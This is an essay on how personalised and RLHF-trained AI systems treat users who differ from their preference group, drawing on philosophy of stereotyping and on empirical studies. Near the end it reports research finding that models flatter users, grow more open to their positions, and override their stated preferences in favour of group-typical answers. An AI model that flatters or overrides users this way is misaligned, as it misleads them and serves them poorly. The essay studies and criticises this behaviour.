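*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses clusters without a proportional guarantee. It divides preferences into three groups with K-means and trains a separate reward model for each, so that a large group cannot outweigh a small one. With three centres, a guarantee based on $n/k$ would protect only groups with at least a third of the users. This method can help smaller groups, but only if K-means finds them. The groups it found matched the true ones with a score of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The study used the reward models to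 score existing responses, not to train a language model.

All these clustering guarantees assume that the distances between people are known, but a preference learner has to estimate them from a few noisy choices. Suppose each user answers ten two-way questions, with a 20% chance of a slip on each. Two users with identical preferences will then disagree on 3.2 answers on average, and two whose preferences differ on one question will disagree on 3.56. Twenty dissenters who want the same thing would therefore appear to be some distance apart. This would enlarge their measured radius, and a centre that gives them the wrong answer could fall within it. Repeating questions about the disputed matter would reduce this error.

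## When a group-typical answer wrongs the person who gets it

Before a system can treat similar people similarly, someone has to decide which differences between people matter, and that is partly a moral question. Philosophers have mostly approached it by asking what is wrong with stereotyping and statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of what is likely for their group. They disagree, partly because a person can object to a group-typical answer for several different reasons.

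### Four complaints

In the feedback example, one of the 20 users who want blunt feedback might complain about any of the following:

| Complaint | Example | Needs a bad outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | Gentle reviews keep missing the faults this user wants to fix | Yes |
| Misdescription | The system stores "cannot take criticism" in the user's profile | No |
| Steering | Answers keep suggesting that people like this user should want gentle feedback | No, pressure is enough |
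| Not being treated as an individual | The system ignores the user's request for blunt feedback, then gives a blunt review by chance | No |

The complaint about service fails if gentle reviews turn out to help this user just as much, but the complaint about being misdescribed can still hold. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, argues that thinking someone stingy or stupid without adequate evidence can do them an injustice even if it never harms them.

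Steering is harder to classify. The complaint is about pressure, so it is valid even if the user resists, though it is more serious when the pressure works. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* describes stereotypes that prescribe what a legitimate member of a group ought to be like. Dissenting members are the obvious targets because they fall short of that standard.

People can also object to not being treated as individuals when the outcome is good. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, describe an admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. Even if Muhammad's grades would have ruled him out anyway, he could object to how the officer decided.

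Scholes (2014) argues in *You are not worth the risk* that employers who reject applicants for smoking or for living in a particular neighbourhood can degrade people and restrict their freedom, even when the law allows it.

### Stereotypes that resist evidence

Blum defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group, held in a way that resists contrary evidence. In his example, someone who was taught that Midwesterners are unfriendly travels to the Midwest, finds people there about as friendly as anywhere else, and drops the belief at once. Blum considers the belief unwarranted and a disservice to Midwesterners, but not a stereotype. A stereotyper would have kept the belief by overlooking the friendly people or counting them as exceptions.

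Preference models can fail to respond to evidence in similar ways. A mixture model has no way to record an exception, and a recommender that offers only group-typical films may never collect choices that contradict the group's pattern. Shrinkage is closer to the traveller, since enough evidence will change the estimate, but a system that badly underestimates the variety within a group may need well over a hundred blunt choices. Blum accepts that the line between a false belief and a stereotype is blurry, but a model this slow to change works like a stereotype in practice.

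Blum also objects that stereotypes hide variety within a group, and his example shows that even a flattering stereotype can do harm. If teachers assume that Asian-American students all do well, they may not notice the ones who need help.

The main objection to this account is that it makes falsehood part of the definition. Most of the cluster does want gentle feedback, and the 20 can still complain. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) argues that someone can fail to treat a woman as an individual by assuming she is empathetic, even if most women are. Beeghly had earlier defended, in *What is a Stereotype?*, a purely descriptive definition that leaves open whether a given stereotype is wrong.

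Blum replies that his definition separates unwarranted generalisations from warranted ones, which raise their own problems. For example, when he wrote, Latino students had the highest school drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks this would not justify a teacher in treating a particular Latino student as a likely drop-out, but might justify watching for early signs of trouble. Similarly, a true statistic about a group is often a good reason for a preference learner to check what a user wants, even when it is a poor reason to assume the answer.

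It is unclear whether software can stereotype anyone, because Blum's account concerns minds and a list of cluster centres probably believes nothing. But he allows for stereotypes that fall short of belief and appear only in behaviour, as when white pedestrians unknowingly grip their bags near a Black man. A stored association that shapes a model's answers has comparable effects. Responsibility lies with the developers, who decide how easily evidence can change that association.

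### What treating someone as an individual could mean

Beeghly starts from a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Staff at Dewey's lunch counter were refusing to serve anyone who looked gay or gender non-conforming because they believed such customers caused trouble. The protesters wanted the staff to judge people by how they behaved. Beeghly points out that this demand would have been just as reasonable if the generalisation had been true.

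Judging people by group membership is not always wrong. Beeghly gives the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket, sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child knows only the stranger's apparent group, yet she has wronged nobody. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity for the view that such judgments are always wrong. For the same reason, guessing a new user's preference from their cluster is not wrong in itself.

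On a more careful reading, a judgment is wrong only if it would stay fixed after the person showed more of themselves. That excuses the child, but it also excuses any of Dewey's staff who would have changed their minds after getting to know their customers. Those staff still wronged the people they turned away. Likewise, a chatbot's ability to learn later does not excuse an insulting first guess.

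Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition avoids the absurdity. As Beeghly quotes it, we treat someone as an individual if and only if our treatment "is informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". By this definition, using a group statistic is not wrong in itself, and ignoring a relevant one could be a mistake.

There is a good argument for treating evidence about a person's group and "individualised" evidence about the person alike. Liu and Liang (2020) describe the objection that individualised evidence also depends on generalisations. If someone calls another person "sweetie", we infer that they are a couple because usually only couples talk that way. Likewise, if a user has chosen the blunt answer ten times, we can predict the eleventh choice only because people's preferences usually persist.

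Beeghly's strongest counterexample is a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. He has no reasonable access to better information, so by this definition he treats them as individuals. Beeghly adds that the definition applies equally well to objects. If Fatima misjudges a cup by ignoring available evidence, she has failed to treat it as an individual, but nobody would call that unethical. Something else must therefore explain why it is wrong to treat a person this way.

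Lippert-Rasmussen can accept the point about the cup, because he does not think failing to treat people as individuals is inherently wrong. He thinks harm makes discrimination wrong. The man on the bus is a harder case for him, since a silent thought may harm nobody.

For software, "reasonably available" creates a loophole. A developer could delete users' stated preferences after every session, leaving only the group statistic. The system would then meet the definition while ignoring everything its users had told it. To close the loophole, we have to apply the standard to the developer's choice of what to record as well as to each answer.

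**Giving weight to people's choices.** Eidelson argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that people, unlike cups, partly make their own characters by choosing projects and commitments, so respecting them as individuals means respecting their autonomy. His "character condition" requires us to give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how someone has exercised that autonomy. Under his "agency condition," predictions about a person must also leave room for them to choose otherwise.

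One of Eidelson's examples is a job applicant with a criminal record who has plainly turned their life around. An employer who looks only at the record ignores what the applicant has done to change. Eidelson thinks inferences from group membership fail to respect someone's individuality only when they crowd out evidence of that person's own choices. He also argues that ignoring race can fail to respect a person when race has shaped the options they had. Deleting all group information from a chatbot would therefore not satisfy him.

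Munch and Knudsen object that wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy but need not disregard their individuality. Eidelson could retreat to the weaker claim that disregarding someone's individuality always involves disregarding their autonomy, but not vice versa. Munch and Knudsen think this may explain why disregarding someone's individuality is wrong, but does not explain what disregarding it means.

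They propose that we should recognise people as agents of the right kind, which sometimes means recognising that someone is acting for a group. Suppose a union's secretary privately opposes a strike that the union has voted for, and asks a chatbot to draft the union's announcement. The chatbot should follow the union's position. If the secretary asks for help with a personal letter about the strike, the secretary's own view should count.

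Another worry about Eidelson's account is that many preferences that differ from the group's hardly define a person. Someone who dislikes coriander has not shaped their life by disliking it. But when they tell a system how they want it to behave, they are still making a choice, and the system can usually respect it with almost no effort.

Beeghly concludes that the complaint about individuality always depends on some other wrong, such as disrespect or harm, and that it covers only some wrongful stereotyping. I think the complaint is still useful, even though we could just name the other wrong, because it identifies what went wrong in the decision. Her argument leaves room for this view. A developer can learn what to change from "you ignored what I told you" but not from "you disrespected me."

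### Beliefs that wrong someone

Basu (2019) argues in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* that people can wrong one another by what they believe. Philosophers in this debate often cite an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin. He was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose that nearly every other Black man in the building worked there. The statistics would have supported her assumption that he did too, but the assumption still seems to have wronged him.

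The obvious objection to Basu's position is that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that nobody can owe it to another person to ignore good evidence. Defenders of the position reply that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. A probability that would justify a guess about someone's taste in music might not justify a demeaning conclusion about them. This view, known as moral encroachment, requires more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, but it doesn't require anyone to believe something false.

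Developers can borrow the idea even if a preference model has no beliefs. An 80% chance is enough to choose a gentle tone, which the user can change in a sentence, but not to store "cannot take criticism" in a profile that will affect other answers. The stored description also adds little beyond what a note about tone would provide.

### Three cases

If a system knows only a new user's preference group, it does nothing wrong by starting with gentle feedback. That guess suits four in five of the group's users, doesn't ignore anything the user has said, and is easy to revise. The other fifth get worse service at first, but a wrong guess does not by itself insult them.

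Whether a group-typical answer wrongs the person who gets it depends on the guess, the stakes and how the system presents it. Eidelson distinguishes disrespect that a practice shows in itself from disrespect that comes from the meaning people attach to it. Telling a user "Because you're a woman, I've kept this gentle" could insult her even if she wanted gentle feedback all along, while giving the same review without the explanation might not. Leaving out information about a grant because most of a student's group is well off risks far more than choosing the wrong tone, so the system should ask whether the student needs the information or include it.

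**A system can let a group's preference override the one a user has stated.** This is the clearest wrong of the three, because the system has evidence of the user's own choice and gives it too little weight. In the persona experiment by Liu, Diab and Fried, language models did this when a group label clashed with a stated opinion.

A user's choice between two drafts is often only evidence of what they want, and a system may fairly discount a single surprising choice. But "be blunt with me" is also a decision about how the user wants to be treated. Even if people misjudge what they want and a good model could predict their satisfaction better than they can, that doesn't justify giving them the group's answer instead. If the system expects the user to regret the request, it can say so once and then comply.

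Systems can also override views that a user has not yet stated. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT the opinions of two invented users on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the user with typically Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the user with typically Democratic ones. Both users held their party's usual view on all four issues, so the study does not show what happens to someone with mixed views. But a real user could share one invented user's four opinions and still disagree with that party on climate policy, and ChatGPT would have the same evidence about the real user as it had about the invented one.

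K-means might put people who write short messages, work late and dislike humour in one hidden cluster. The cluster matches no social group, nobody would call themselves a member, and there is no popular image of such people. Is it stereotyping to give one of them the cluster's typical answer?

Someone can stereotype a group without drawing on a popular image of it. Blum describes a man who meets a few dishonest Finnish-Americans and decides that Finnish-Americans are dishonest, even though the wider culture has no such stereotype. But Finnish-Americans are a recognised social group, while a hidden cluster may be closer to what Munch and Knudsen call a random group, such as people with the same shoe size.

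Beeghly uses "stereotyping" to mean judging someone by real or apparent group membership. In that sense, giving someone their cluster's typical answer is stereotyping if a cluster counts as a group. But the answer lacks the social meaning that stereotypes can have, because it does not repeat an old insult or add to a stigma that members face elsewhere. The complaints about service and ignored choices still apply, since neither depends on whether the group has a name.

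A hidden cluster can also gain social importance. Munch and Knudsen describe social kinds as classifications that constrain people socially or give them opportunities. If lenders, employers and schools all relied on the same cluster, belonging to it would begin to limit people's lives, much as belonging to a familiar group can. And a cluster that looks arbitrary may consist mostly of older users or of one ethnic group. A developer can check for this if some users have volunteered their demographics.

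In one respect, members of a hidden cluster are worse off than members of a named group. A woman who gets condescending advice may suspect the reason and compare notes with other women, whereas a person in cluster 37 doesn't know that the cluster exists or who else is in it.

### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers have long debated a related problem. States sometimes give religious or cultural minorities special rights so that the majority cannot overwhelm them. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights*, points out that these groups contain their own minorities, and that the reasons for protecting a group from the wider society are also reasons for protecting its dissenters from the group. Okin (1999), in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, argues that group rights can strengthen the men who already hold power within a community, especially if those men negotiate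 on its behalf.

Giving a community its own reward model can have the same effect. Suppose a system serves 900 users who want answer X and a community of 100, of whom 80 want Y and 20 want X. With one model for everybody, all 1,000 get X, which suits 920 of them. If the community gets its own model, its members get Y, and the number of users who get the answer they want rises to 980. This is clearly better on average and corrects a real neglect of the community. But the 20 dissenters, who got what they wanted from the shared model, no longer do, because of a measure intended to protect their group.

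Okin's concern about spokesmen also applies to the annotators who rate answers on a community's behalf. Their ratings determine which answers the model treats as typical, and if the annotators are mostly the community's more established members, the model will learn those members' idea of the community. A more varied panel would make the typical answer more representative, but it would not help someone whose views are still far from typical. Developers therefore also need to measure how well the model serves different members of the community. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that justice concerns individuals, and that group averages ignore how benefits and harms are distributed within a group.

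The best-known defence of letting groups run their own affairs is that dissenters can leave. *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (Kukathas, 1992) treats cultural communities as associations whose authority depends on their members' freedom to leave. Green replies that leaving a religion or culture can be so wrenching that the mere possibility of leaving does not excuse how the group treats those who stay. Okin's argument supports this reply, since the members with the least power often have the fewest means of leaving.

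People could leave a cluster without losing their family or faith, so a right to leave looks more promising here. But Kukathas's argument relies on people knowing that they belong and accepting it by staying. Users seldom know which cluster they are in, so staying cannot count as consent. A dissenting member also does not want to leave altogether, because the cluster predicts most of their preferences well and they would lose those good predictions to escape one bad one.

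### What leaving would require

Users first need to know that a system is making an assumption about them. The system doesn't have to name a group, which could itself be insulting. It could say, "I've kept this gentle, but I can be blunter," so that the user knows what it has assumed and how to change it, and it could explain where the assumption came from if asked. Like asking the user a question, adding such a note is most useful when the group is divided or a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

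People who get a group-typical answer that doesn't fit them need a way to correct the assumption behind it. The correction should apply only to the matter they corrected, last beyond the conversation, and outweigh the group's preference. ChatGPT offered some of this in 2025. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, users could write standing instructions, ask what the system had stored about them, delete memories and switch the memory feature off.

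Users had less control over what the system saved. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated each opinion up to ten times, ChatGPT saved nothing. It saved a view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, but did not save a view on gun rights after eleven. A dissenter who had explained an unusual preference at length could reasonably but wrongly assume it had been saved. Written instructions avoid this problem, and a system could offer to create one whenever a user states a lasting preference.

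Opting out is the last resort, and its benefit is limited. A system that stops using someone's cluster still needs a default, which will probably be the average of all users. Suppose two equal clusters have centres at 2 and 8 on the ten-point bluntness scale. A user in the first cluster who wants 10 is 8 points from its centre. After opting out, they are still 5 points from the overall average. If they correct that one preference instead, they get exactly what they want, and the system can still use the cluster to predict their other preferences.

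An opt-out also has to apply to traits the model infers. Removing "aged 60" from a profile achieves little if the model infers the user's age from their writing and adjusts its answers anyway. A developer can test for this by comparing the answers that opted-out users from different groups get to the same question.

### Where following dissent should stop

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes setting limits in tiers. The law imposes restrictions that nobody can switch off, the model's provider can add its own, and users may adapt what remains. This structure is sensible, but it leaves open what belongs in the provider's tier, where a majority's taste could easily be mistaken for a safety rule.

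Harm to other people is a good reason for a limit. If a user wants help humiliating a colleague, the colleague would be harmed whether or not the user's group approves. The company should be able to say who would be harmed and how, and it can't do that just by pointing out that a preference is rare or unpopular.

Facts do not depend on a user's preferences. One of Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's invented users was worried about vaccination. A system can respect that worry by discussing side effects in detail and without condescension, but the rate of side effects is the same whoever asks. Likewise, if most of a group believes something false, the system should not give the group's members that falsehood as their group-typical answer.

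The limit on **flattery** is the hardest to apply, because a system that adapts to someone's values can slide into agreeing with whatever they say. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) studied how personal information affects this. They gave nine language models questions with and without a short description of an invented user, including details such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared the two answers. In the table, 50% would mean the description made no difference.

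| Personalised answer had more of | Personal advice | Cases where the user was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

When the models knew more about the user, they became warmer and less direct, but no more willing to accept the user's view of the problem. In personal advice, they challenged it more often. They were also just as likely to hold the user responsible when the user was at fault. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can adapt its tone to a person without giving up its own assessment.

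The results were worse in debates. When the user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, personalised answers were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. In the one model that Kelley and Riedl tested for this, demographic facts alone produced the effect, while irrelevant text did not. The models were also more open with invented users whose descriptions suggested they liked validation. A person who fits such a description but wants a real argument would therefore tend to get a group-typical answer that agrees with them more than is helpful.

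Because a model can be open to a user's arguments without giving in to them, Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model. The model did not abandon its position significantly more often when it knew the user's description, but it did when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. In conversations where a user argued for something that would undermine their long-term goal, such as training without injury, personal arguments also made the model more likely to side with what the user wanted at that moment.

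These users were simulated, and a language model judged the answers, so the effects could be larger or smaller with real people. Personal experience can also be a good reason to change position. A user's old knee injury is a good reason to change a training plan, but not to change one's mind about biofuels. To test for the difference, a developer could give the model the same facts about someone other than the user. If the advice changes only when the user is the one who wants the change, the model is probably flattering them.

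For someone who disagrees with their group, the distinction between a lasting preference and a passing one matters as much as the distinction between fact and taste. A user who has asked for blunt feedback may well protest when they get it. If the system turns gentle at the first complaint, it stops following the preference that set this user apart from the group. It could instead ask whether they want to change the setting, and keep it if they say no.
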